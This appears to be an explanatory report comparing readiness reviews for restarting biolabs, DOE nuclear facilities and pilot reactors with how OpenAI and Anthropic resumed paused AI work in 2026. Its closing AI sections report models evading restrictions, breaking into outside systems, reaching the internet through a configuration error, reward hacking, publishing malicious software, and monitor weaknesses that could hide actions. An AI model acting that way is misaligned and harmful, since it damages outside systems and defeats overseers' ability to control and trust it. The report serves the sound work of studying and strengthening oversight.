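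Court challenges and city approval took more years. In *Testimony of Seth Jaffe on Behalf of Boston University*, given while Boston was considering an ordinance on level 4 research, Jaffe stresses that two expert panels and both state and federal judges examined the risk review. The university prepared its application to the Boston Public Health Commission in 2014, and the city gave final approval on 6 December 2017. The first Ebola samples arrived in August 2018, according to *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is built*, from When and Where in Boston. That was almost ten years after the building was complete, though the city had allowed level 2 work since March 2012.

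Both federal assessments found the risk to the public very small, but the university's support for that conclusion and the conditions on the work changed between the two. The first assessment concentrated on a major building failure, while the second also considered ordinary accidents to workers, the area where Fort Detrick's problems arose. The city's permit required a biosafety manual, a hazard evaluation and, under Boston University's *Disease Surveillance Plan* (2014), a medical surveillance programme for staff. Ebola and Marburg were the only level 4 pathogens approved at first. According to Boston University, staff must also check the containment and life support systems each day and record the result before work begins.

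Most of the opposition, though, was to the location, and no check on a finished laboratory can settle that dispute. If NIH had done the broader assessment before it approved construction, the argument would have been about a plan rather than a $200 million building that could not do the work it was built for.

### Approval by suite, study or organism

| Approval | What it covered | What the approving body looked at |
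|---|---|---|
| Fort Detrick, late 2018 | Level 3 rooms under modified procedures | Training records, staff interviews, new procedures, tours of the rooms |
| Fort Detrick, early 2019 | The chemical system, with probably one level 4 suite to open first | Equipment tests, spore trial, plans, signed statement |
| Fort Detrick, from November 2019 | One set of studies at a time | A new inspection, then a review of each set by the Army and CDC |
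| Fort Detrick, March 2020 | The whole registration | A further visit after four months of limited work |
| Boston, December 2017 | Level 4 work, at first on Ebola and Marburg | Permit application, safety plans, a public meeting on training and precautions |

Opening one suite at a time makes sense when the faulty equipment serves particular rooms, as it did in 2018. By late 2019 the problems also included how people worked, and inspecting a suite reveals little about that. Approving each study separately let CDC and the Army consider how the workers involved would handle the organism being studied. This takes more of the regulator's time, which is probably why nobody runs a laboratory that way permanently.

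### The power to stop work

CDC issued its order one day after the second breach, and the laboratory could not legally continue its work without its registration. The Board, by contrast, could only advise DOE outside Rocky Flats, so the Secretary was able to approve HB-Line's restart in 1992 before the Board finished deliberating.

But the power to stop work did not make CDC better at judging when to let it start. Its inspectors had visited twice in the autumn of 2018 and rejected two sets of answers, yet still accepted a system that nobody was monitoring. HB-Line's first reviews had failed in much the same way. CDC's advantage was that it kept inspecting after the restart, sometimes with almost no warning, and could withdraw its approval when it found that it had been wrong.

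The Board publishes its recommendations, so other sites can learn what was wrong with a review. By contrast, CDC's findings on Fort Detrick reached the public through a local newspaper and a records request, with the agents, the rooms and the nature of the July breaches blacked out. Some of that secrecy protects the pathogens from thieves, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the corrections matched the faults or asking CDC why it was satisfied in February 2019.

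## Test reactors and the shorter review of 2026

CDC could shut the Fort Detrick laboratory because it was a regulator from another department. The Department of Energy (DOE) writes the readiness rules for its own sites, and in August 2026 it cut them back.

The Transient Reactor Test Facility (TREAT), at DOE's Idaho site, exposes samples of nuclear fuel to short, intense bursts of power to find out how the fuel would behave in an accident. It stopped in 1994 and restarted in November 2017. The 2010 order required both the contractor and DOE to review the restart of a category 1 or 2 facility after a shutdown that long. The 2026 order normally allows the contractor to review and approve such a restart alone.

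### Four versions of one order

DOE's readiness order is numbered 425.1, with a letter for each edition. DOE wrote a separate version for its Office of Nuclear Energy in August 2025.

| | 425.1D (2010) | 425.1E (2024) | Office of Nuclear Energy's order (2025) | 425.1F (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Idle time that leads to a review | 6 months (category 1) or 12 months (2 and 3) | 12 months, or up to 18 with approval | 24 months | 24 months |
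| Number of reviews | Usually two, the contractor's and then DOE's | Usually two, side by side in limited cases | One, by DOE or the contractor | One, by DOE or the contractor |
| Who approves a category 2 restart after long idleness | Programme head or a delegate | Programme head or a delegate | Senior contractor official | Senior contractor official |
| Who may not review | Anyone directly responsible for the work; for a full ORR, no senior member from the responsible line offices | Anyone directly responsible for the work | The same, but for DOE's team members only "to the maximum extent possible" | The same as in 2025 |
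| Expected length | About two weeks on site for a full review, in DOE's handbook | None set | Normally three weeks for a DOE review | Normally three weeks for a DOE review |

The Department of Energy's 2025 order covers the facilities that its nuclear energy office runs or authorises, on or off DOE land. A year later DOE applied nearly the same text to the whole department, including the weapons sites.

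### One review in place of two

The rank of the approving official determines who conducts the review. Under the Department of Energy's 2026 order, DOE reviews the first start of a reactor or a new nuclear facility, a conversion to a new nuclear mission, and any restart after DOE ordered a shutdown for safety reasons. The contractor reviews its own restart after a long idle period or a major modification. For a facility outside DOE's sites, a DOE official approves every start, so DOE always conducts the review.

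The 2013 pause at the Los Alamos plutonium facility was officially the laboratory director's own decision. Under the 2026 order, the contractor could therefore have reviewed and approved the restart alone, unless DOE had stepped in. If it had done so alone, no federal team would have made the 2016 finding about the tube above molten plutonium.

The three-week schedule allows one week for reading documents, one on site for interviews and demonstrations, and one for writing the report. This is less of a cut than it seems, because DOE's old handbook already set aside most of the second week on site for writing. The time saved comes mainly from dropping the other review and the weeks between the two reviews.

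The contractor now has more influence over what Department of Energy (DOE) reviewers see. Under the 2024 order, DOE's managers wrote the plan for DOE's review, and the review team then wrote its own criteria. Under the 2026 order, the contractor writes a single plan, including the demonstrations, interviews and drills it proposes, and a DOE official approves it. The order has no separate step in which the team writes its criteria, though reviewers can still ask difficult questions in interviews.

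The order also cuts the number of documents a contractor must prepare, from five in 2024 to three in 2026. The new list omits the memorandum certifying that the facility is ready, which the Board had insisted on in 1993. The contractor must still complete the prerequisites or have approved compensatory measures for those it has not met. Notice of a planned start has dropped from about a year to 90 days.

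Three other changes weaken the checks on DOE itself:

- The order now forbids a contractor's reviewers to assess work for which they are directly responsible, but only tells DOE to avoid this as far as possible for its own team members. DOE therefore holds its reviewers to a looser rule than its contractors'.
- After a safety shutdown, the DOE official who approves the safety basis, or a delegate, can approve the restart. Previously the approval had to come from the level of the official who had ordered the shutdown.
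- DOE's independent oversight office has no listed duties. In 2024 it was to review start-ups as appropriate and receive a copy of every final report. Sending it a copy is now optional, though other DOE rules may still allow it to observe.

The last change could make future reviews harder to judge, because much of what outsiders know about the weaknesses of the Idaho and Los Alamos reviews comes from that office's reports.

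### What survives

A category 1 or 2 facility still can't start without a review and an approval, and contractors still may not create a similar process to avoid the order. The 2024 order's main rules on leaving out core requirements, closing findings and recording dissent remain, as does the requirement for a staged start-up plan. DOE's reviewers found these plans inadequate at the Idaho waste plant and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP).

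There are now fourteen core requirements instead of seventeen, but they cover most of the same topics. For each topic, reviewers also check things like whether there are enough qualified people and whether managers resolve problems found in earlier assessments. Two of the fourteen concern DOE's own field staff and apply only when DOE holds the review. When a contractor reviews itself, no one has to assess whether the local DOE office is fit to oversee the restarted plant. Reviewers who assessed this at WIPP in 2016 found a shortage of qualified staff in the field office.

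As with DOE's new accelerator order, existing contracts keep their older terms until DOE amends them, so sites may follow different rules for some time.

### Whether anyone applied the 2024 order

The 2024 order probably never took effect at most sites. Sites did not have to comply until one year after DOE issued a revised version of Standard 3006, its technical guide to readiness reviews. The 2026 order, which cancelled the 2024 one after 22 months, still refers to the 2010 edition of that standard, so DOE had evidently not issued the revision. A programme head could approve a different schedule, so a site may have adopted the 2024 order early.

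If most contracts still contain the 2010 terms, the sites they cover will go straight from the 2010 rules to the 2026 rules. DOE will then have no experience with the intermediate rules, which allowed a facility to stay idle for up to 18 months only with a technical justification and senior approval.

### The argument over repeat reviews

DOE's fullest defence of allowing longer shutdowns without a new readiness review is a letter to the Board from then Secretary of Energy Granholm (2024). She argued that the 12-month limit forced reviews "regardless of safety needs". She wrote that some sites had struggled to resume operations before the limit ran out, and that those that missed it had to repeat the review, which disrupted their plans and used staff time without making the facility any safer. In her view, readiness depended on whether people kept their skills, equipment stayed reliable and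 staff kept up with process changes, and the revised standard would contain criteria for judging this.

The argument is reasonable. A crew that trains every week in a well-maintained plant may be readier after 14 idle months than a crew in a neglected plant after 10, and a rule that encourages managers to run a plant just to beat a deadline is a poor safety rule. But Granholm gave no figures for the number of repeat reviews, their cost or how often they found something important. A count of pre-start findings in reviews after 12 to 18 idle months would have made the argument more persuasive.

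The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023) had objected to the draft's 18-month limit in December 2023. DOE had used 12 months as the maximum since 1993, and the Board thought a longer shutdown could worsen the effects of lost practice, new crews and managers, unreliable equipment and altered procedures. The draft did not explicitly justify the longer limit or require compensatory measures. If DOE kept the 18 months, the Board wanted operators to run the process without nuclear material after the first 12 months, in a properly planned exercise. DOE did not adopt this proposal.

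The Board also objected to parallel reviews. A DOE team that works alongside the contractor's can't check how well the contractor has corrected the problems it found, because the contractor hasn't corrected them yet. The Board cited a new process for purifying uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, where DOE's field office had recently approved parallel reviews without the higher approval that the 2010 order required. Granholm replied that working in parallel let DOE watch the contractor's review as it happened. That is an advantage, but at WIPP several problems came back after the contractor had supposedly corrected them, and only a later review could have discovered that.

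The Board had asked DOE for a report and briefing within 45 days. Twelve days after that deadline, the Department of Energy (2024) wrote that it was still evaluating the concerns, and the Board wrote again in February. DOE briefed the Board in June, then clarified its definition of a parallel review and approved the order in September. The final version ruled out parallel reviews for new facilities, for restarts after a safety shutdown and in four other cases. The written report was supposed to inform the order, but it reached the Board in late November, two months after DOE approved the order.

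The 2026 order goes well beyond what either side was arguing about, and it gives no reasons. It doubles the 12-month limit without requiring anyone's permission. The 2024 letter does not argue for abolishing either the DOE review or the contractor review, and describes the two as routinely taking place one after the other.

It does answer part of the Board's first objection. An idle facility that meets the five conditions described earlier, such as current procedures and continued training, does not count as shut down. These conditions describe readiness better than a date does. But a facility's own managers will usually be the first to judge whether they have met the conditions, and a calendar limit requires a review even when they wrongly think they have. The run without nuclear material that the Board proposed would have been one way to check their judgment.

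### A Board with one member

By 2026 the Board was in a poor position to object. It lost its quorum on 31 January 2025, and since October 2025 only one of its five seats has been filled, by Patricia Lee. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the Board needs a quorum for certain formal actions, which probably include recommendations like 92-6. The Board's technical staff continue to visit the sites, and senior officials may still require reports from DOE.

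In a March 2026 letter signed by Lee alone, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained that DOE was rewriting its safety directives outside the process the two bodies had agreed on in 2022, which let the Board's staff see drafts and comment on them. The Board no longer knew which standards DOE was changing, so it could not draw up its annual list of standards to review. It asked for drafts and a briefing within 30 days. The letter came almost five months before the 2026 readiness order and does not mention it, so the Board was objecting to how DOE was making rules, not to the shorter review.

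According to the same letter, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in December 2025 cancelled the directives for a review of nuclear safety oversight that its headquarters had held every two years for nearly two decades. Those reviews gave technical support to the senior official who must agree to any exemption from the readiness order.

The Board also had difficulty getting information. A dispute over its access to staff and records at DOE sites, apparently resolved four years earlier, had resumed by April 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access*. In July, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reminded Congress that it had already raised concerns about delayed responses, although DOE had not formally refused any request as of January. The Board cannot block a start at most sites, so it relies on seeing documents in time to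 comment publicly on them.

### The reactor pilot programme

The first prominent starts under the shorter rules were of small experimental reactors. In May 2025 an executive order directed DOE to bring at least three advanced reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. DOE chose 11 projects that August, according to Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*. The companies pay for their own reactors, which DOE authorises as research projects. Commercial plants still need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

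DOE created a second scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, in March 2026 for projects outside the first group. At least five reactors from the two schemes had started by November.

| Reactor and company | Site | First criticality | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June 2026 | Tests at essentially no power, with less than a month of operation planned |
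| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | 18 June | Power increases from 23 June |
| Unity, Deployable Energy (Launch Pad) | Idaho National Laboratory | Shortly before 4 July | The company aims at sites without reliable power |
| Critical Test Reactor, Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | The company is building a full-power version on the same land |
| Groves-1, Oklo | Near Lockhart, Texas | August | DOE lifted its last restriction on operation, as Oklo announced in November |

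The Department of Energy (2026) announced Aalo's reactor as the fourth to start ahead of its goal. But DOE had described the goal as three reactors outside the national laboratories, and three of the four were at the Idaho laboratory. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* (2026) points out that Unity also belonged to the Launch Pad, not the pilot programme. Ward 250 was therefore the only pilot reactor to meet the stricter version of the goal by the deadline.

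### The reviews and the deadline

Because DOE's nuclear energy office runs the pilot programme, its 2025 order should apply to the reactors, which would then need one review by DOE and approval by the Secretary of Energy or a delegate. The trade press still uses the old name for the review. Power Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reports that DOE approved Ward 250's final safety analysis on 23 April, which cleared the way for the "Operational Readiness Review". The article does not give the review's length or findings.

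Ward 250 went critical eight weeks after DOE approved its safety analysis. A normal three-week review would have left five weeks for everything else that depended on the approval, including correcting the findings. Aalo had just over nine weeks from approval to criticality, and Tomorrow's World Today's *Four U.S. Nuclear Companies Recognized for Critical Milestone* (2026) puts the reactor's start at 12:20 a.m. on the day of the deadline. Under the old handbook's timetable, the two reviews alone would have taken about ten weeks, longer than either interval.

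The Secretary had to both approve the starts and meet the President's deadline, much as WIPP's field office had to approve a restart whose schedule it also managed. Such a deadline doesn't prove that anyone hurried a review, but nobody outside DOE can easily check without the findings, and the Board oversees defence facilities, not private test reactors.

Breakthrough Journal defends the programme, arguing that a developer should find problems in a cheap prototype rather than in the first commercial plant. It accepts that the date was chosen for effect but thinks the deadline pushed some companies to break the industry's habit of decade-long development. The Idaho waste plant, which followed only two runs of a small pilot, supports the argument for prototypes.

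Two of the companies had also run their equipment hot before using nuclear material, a step DOE postponed at that plant. Power Magazine's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (2026) describes more than six months of full-power heat tests in an electrically heated prototype. Valar ran a non-nuclear prototype for five months, with two maintenance outages. It also tested a core at Los Alamos in November 2025, in 10 critical and 26 subcritical arrangements.

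### What the first results can show

At essentially no power, a reactor produces little heat and few of the radioactive products that make an accident dangerous, so a light review of Mark-0 was probably proportionate. But the test's success is weak evidence about later reactors, because Mark-0 had no system for removing heat and so could not test the equipment that keeps a working reactor from overheating. DOE still claimed that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely", as Rigzone reports. The Idaho laboratory's director was more careful and stressed that it was not full-power operation.

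Ward 250 is a better test because Valar installed its cooling, controls and power systems before the first chain reaction, although its initial power is only 100 kilowatts of heat. According to *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026), a personal newsletter, the company began raising the power five days after criticality and used the reactor to run a computer chip on 1 July. It would be useful to know whether DOE reviewed criticality and power operation together or separately, because the 2025 order allows a review in segments, such as one for receiving and loading fuel and another for the start.

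DOE can still require its approval after a reactor's first start, as it did with Groves-1. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026) describes a hold point that the reactor could not pass without DOE's agreement. Oklo announced that DOE had cleared the hold point about three months after criticality, which allowed the company to operate the reactor without restrictions for the first time. DOE could therefore consider what the crew had done with a live reactor before deciding.

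DOE extended the shorter rules to its weapons sites on 5 August 2026, two months after the first pilot reactor went critical. The four reactors that had started by then were new, small and mostly running at almost no power, whereas many weapons facilities are old plants holding large amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium. The pilot programme therefore could not have shown whether one review was enough for those facilities, though other Idaho facilities may have gained experience since August 2025.

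Last Energy, which plans to test the full-size core of its commercial reactor in Texas, may be a harder case. DOE approved its safety analysis in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026), and the readiness review is the last step before permission to start. The company has not given a start date.

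## How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted paused work in 2026

Under DOE's rules, the Secretary of Energy or a delegate approves the first start of a pilot reactor. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, chose on their own to pause some of their most advanced work in 2026, and they also decided when to resume it. Most of what outsiders know about these restarts comes from the companies' own posts, which describe the new safeguards in fair detail but include almost nothing about who judged them good enough.

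A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains it further. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many tasks involve running code, so engineers put the model in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Because the model acts while it trains, an RL run is more like operating a plant than building one, and a gap in the sandbox can let the model affect systems outside it. In internal deployment, employees use a model for practical work before or without a public release, often giving it access to the company's code and messages.

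### The model withdrawn from internal use

OpenAI had a model designed to work alone on hard problems for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company used it under monitoring. They found that it sometimes worked around its restrictions to finish a task, which OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes four changes:

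- new tests based on the failures that staff had seen;
- further training, partly because the model had become worse at remembering instructions during long sessions;
- a monitor that examines the whole course of a session instead of single actions, and can pause it;
- better ways for users to see what the model has done and to intervene.

Staff then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged that all those they missed were low severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion.

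Testing a repair against the fault that prompted it is good practice, but this test was small. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, and it acknowledged that the model would not necessarily misbehave the same way on a second run, so some of the replays may not have tested the repair. The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. A reviewer who rated actions by their potential harm might have rated this one as more severe.

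When the monitor pauses a session, the user examines it and can let the model continue. This keeps false alarms from holding up work, but it gives the decision to the person who wants the task finished. OpenAI has not published the dates of its pause in the work, so the length of that pause is unknown. The July post also does not name an approver or an outside checker.

### The two-week pause and the largest run

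In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing any work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

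By 7 August, OpenAI had another reason for caution, because early evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the breach, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its written policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during such a model's development as well as before its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. As far as the public record shows, the government had no part in approving the restart.

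The new requirements included stronger sandboxes for code written by models, and network controls designed to stop one compromised workload from reaching the internet by itself. OpenAI had previously monitored only the runs it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring of all RL training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If the monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on continuing. The managers of the Idaho waste plant had no such rule when they kept heating it after an unexplained event.

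Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of leaving research idle.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It first used smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that the model behaves as its developers intend). CERN similarly raised its collider's energy in steps, but it had calculated what energy the joints could tolerate, whereas OpenAI did not publish how much evidence of alignment would be enough.

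OpenAI started or restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August and "previously paused" in September, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a first start or a restart.

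The same September post contains some evidence of better behaviour. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and added tempting targets outside the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra. Reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour, so good results from one version are limited evidence about the next.

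### The September pause and the terms on which it ended

On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The incident happened 23 days after the large run restarted, though news reports do not identify the model's training run.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reduced the number of services through which a model might reach the internet, but it kept some for logging, metrics and authentication when it restarted in August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI later set its own agents to attack these services, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. Many of those weaknesses were probably there on 28 August, when the company judged its safeguards sufficient. Similarly,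 workers at Savannah River's HB-Line were contaminated in 1991, a week after two reviews had cleared the facility to run.

The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI fixed the faults its agents had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control system that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI built it into the shared infrastructure, so it works even for research projects that have no shutdown mechanism of their own.

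The main condition of the restart was that frontier training would have no live internet access. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not specify those safeguards. The restriction therefore has no clear end point, unlike CERN's energy limit, which CERN would lift once it had repaired the joints.

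Before the restart, OpenAI tested its containment far more aggressively than a readiness reviewer tests a plant. A DOE team watches a drill, whereas OpenAI's agents tried to defeat the controls and found real ways to do so. However, OpenAI ran the test on itself, and its published conclusion is cautious. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There may still be routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would notice, so the monitors' reliability matters a great deal.

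Independent evidence about the monitors is mixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. DOE's 2010 order would not have let a plant start on that basis, because it required someone chosen by the approval authority to check each pre-start correction.

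The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Until then, no one outside OpenAI could comment on the terms of the restart unless the company had told them privately.

Cutting off internet access reduces the hazard itself, as Los Alamos did when it lowered the permitted amounts of plutonium in 2013. It also makes research harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an OpenAI security engineer who said in September that training depends on many outside tools, and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that fully separating data centres from the internet would in effect require moving research teams into them, and he doubted that this was worthwhile for one company acting alone. OpenAI's use of stored web pages avoids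 some of these difficulties. Anthropic had also begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was not acting alone.

OpenAI added more outside checks in November, after the restart, by signing agreements with four evaluators. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and the staff responsible. The agreements followed a lawsuit in which California accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Like CDC's later inspections at Fort Detrick, METR's assessment could examine work in progress, but METR cannot stop a run.

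### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites it as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI decided not to start this release, so there is no restart to assess.

The November post also describes a more regular process, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before it moves to external deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI can withhold a model from the public and still deploy it internally, where employees can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and code. OpenAI therefore needs to decide separately whether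 its staff can use a model that it considers unfit for release.

### Anthropic's freeze in April

Anthropic's first such stop in 2026 was small and came after it saw signs in February that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly). Staff discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments before continuing.

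By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because the model might learn to hide its thinking. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff used the freeze to write a common specification for rewards and environments, rebuild the review process, and flag more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could enter another training run.

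This kind of certification resembles a DOE prerequisite because an environment must conform to the specification before it can be used in training. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning. The Board had asked for written criteria at HB-Line for a similar reason, after managers reclassified safety issues as ones that could wait.

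Anthropic also assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, and set exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. Most teams had met them by early summer. The criteria are not public.

### Anthropic's pauses after the July incidents

In July, Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, because an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident in August. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations too. For several weeks, it also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for those models.

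Each kind of work resumed on its own terms:

| Paused work | What Anthropic did before it resumed | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cybersecurity evaluations | Added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person; searched recent records for escapes; moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes | Running |
| External cybersecurity evaluations | Asked partners to commit to a set of safety practices | Running |
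| Higher-risk RL environments | Added a similar classifier, adapted so that training would not reward evading it | Mostly running; some awaiting manual review or an updated classifier |

The practices for partners amount to a small readiness review before each evaluation. The partner confirms that the sandbox has no unintended connection and that the task is solvable, since agents with an impossible task tend to look for solutions elsewhere. The model also tries to escape the sandbox under close human supervision. These checks directly address the July fault, but Anthropic had relied on a partner's configuration being correct, and its August post does not explain how it will check that partners keep their commitments.

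Anthropic disclosed the pauses on 31 August. Two weeks earlier, it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The statements are compatible because Anthropic had paused only certain environments, not all training. But some of that work was probably on hold in mid-August, and readers comparing the two companies then could not have known.

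### What Anthropic learned after restarting

Evaluations resumed before Anthropic had finished analyzing the incidents. Its initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some in which the model had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation that METR had agreed to conduct, staff noticed the omission and found a fourth incident, from January. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

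Anthropic then tested its safeguards against the incidents. The new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Approving the restart on the strength of the transcript reviews would therefore have been overconfident, and the live monitors and the closed internet connection were better grounds.

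Those grounds mattered because newer models still showed the behaviour, though less often. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning. But the company acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added such a test, which should catch a repeat of this incident but may not catch a different one.

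METR's investigation was to last eight weeks, with an optional extension, and METR could interview employees and see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The investigation was about the incidents, so it was not a check on whether work should resume.

### The restarts against four tests

DOE's best reviews have written criteria set in advance, reviewers independent of the work, findings sorted by urgency, and a named official who approves the start. The AI companies' restarts had few of these features.

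| Restart | Criteria set beforehand | Independent reviewers | Findings sorted by urgency | Named approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | None public | None named | Missed actions rated by severity | None |
| OpenAI, August | Framework required safeguards, without a measurable threshold for restarting | None named | Work sorted by risk | None |
| OpenAI, 1 October | None public | Fixes from an outside review not verified | None public | None |
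| Anthropic, April freeze | Specification written during the freeze | None named | Flawed environments removed until fixed | None |
| Anthropic, August | Conditions written during the pauses | Outside investigation not complete | Work sorted by risk | None |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while some work was still on hold. A company that writes its restart conditions during a pause can set them at whatever level it expects to reach by its preferred restart date. A fair defence is that nobody had experience of these failures, so nobody had a list of conditions ready. DOE also handled its restarts case by case until late 1991. By 28 September, OpenAI had accepted the need for something more formal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documents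 a condition of continuing any frontier RL run.

Both companies mostly sorted work by risk, letting low-risk tasks resume while riskier ones waited, as Los Alamos did in 2004. DOE also sorts the defects within each facility into those that must be fixed before restart and those that can wait, and the WIPP review lists the 15 findings left until after the restart. Neither AI company has published such a list for a run it restarted, although each has described some remaining weaknesses in general terms.

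The approver's identity is the simplest fact to disclose. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group recommends safeguards for deployment, "OpenAI Leadership" accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. This specifies a level of management without naming a person, and it does not establish who cleared the August run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly explained why the company had slowed down, but that does not show that he approved the restart.

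At WIPP, DOE named Jeffrey Carswell as the approval authority, so anyone could see that he belonged to the office responsible for the schedule. Axios reported in August that both AI companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, which gives their managers a strong reason to keep releasing new models. If a company doesn't name the person who approved a restart, outsiders can't tell whether that person was also responsible for the next release.

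## A readiness review for AI training and internal deployment

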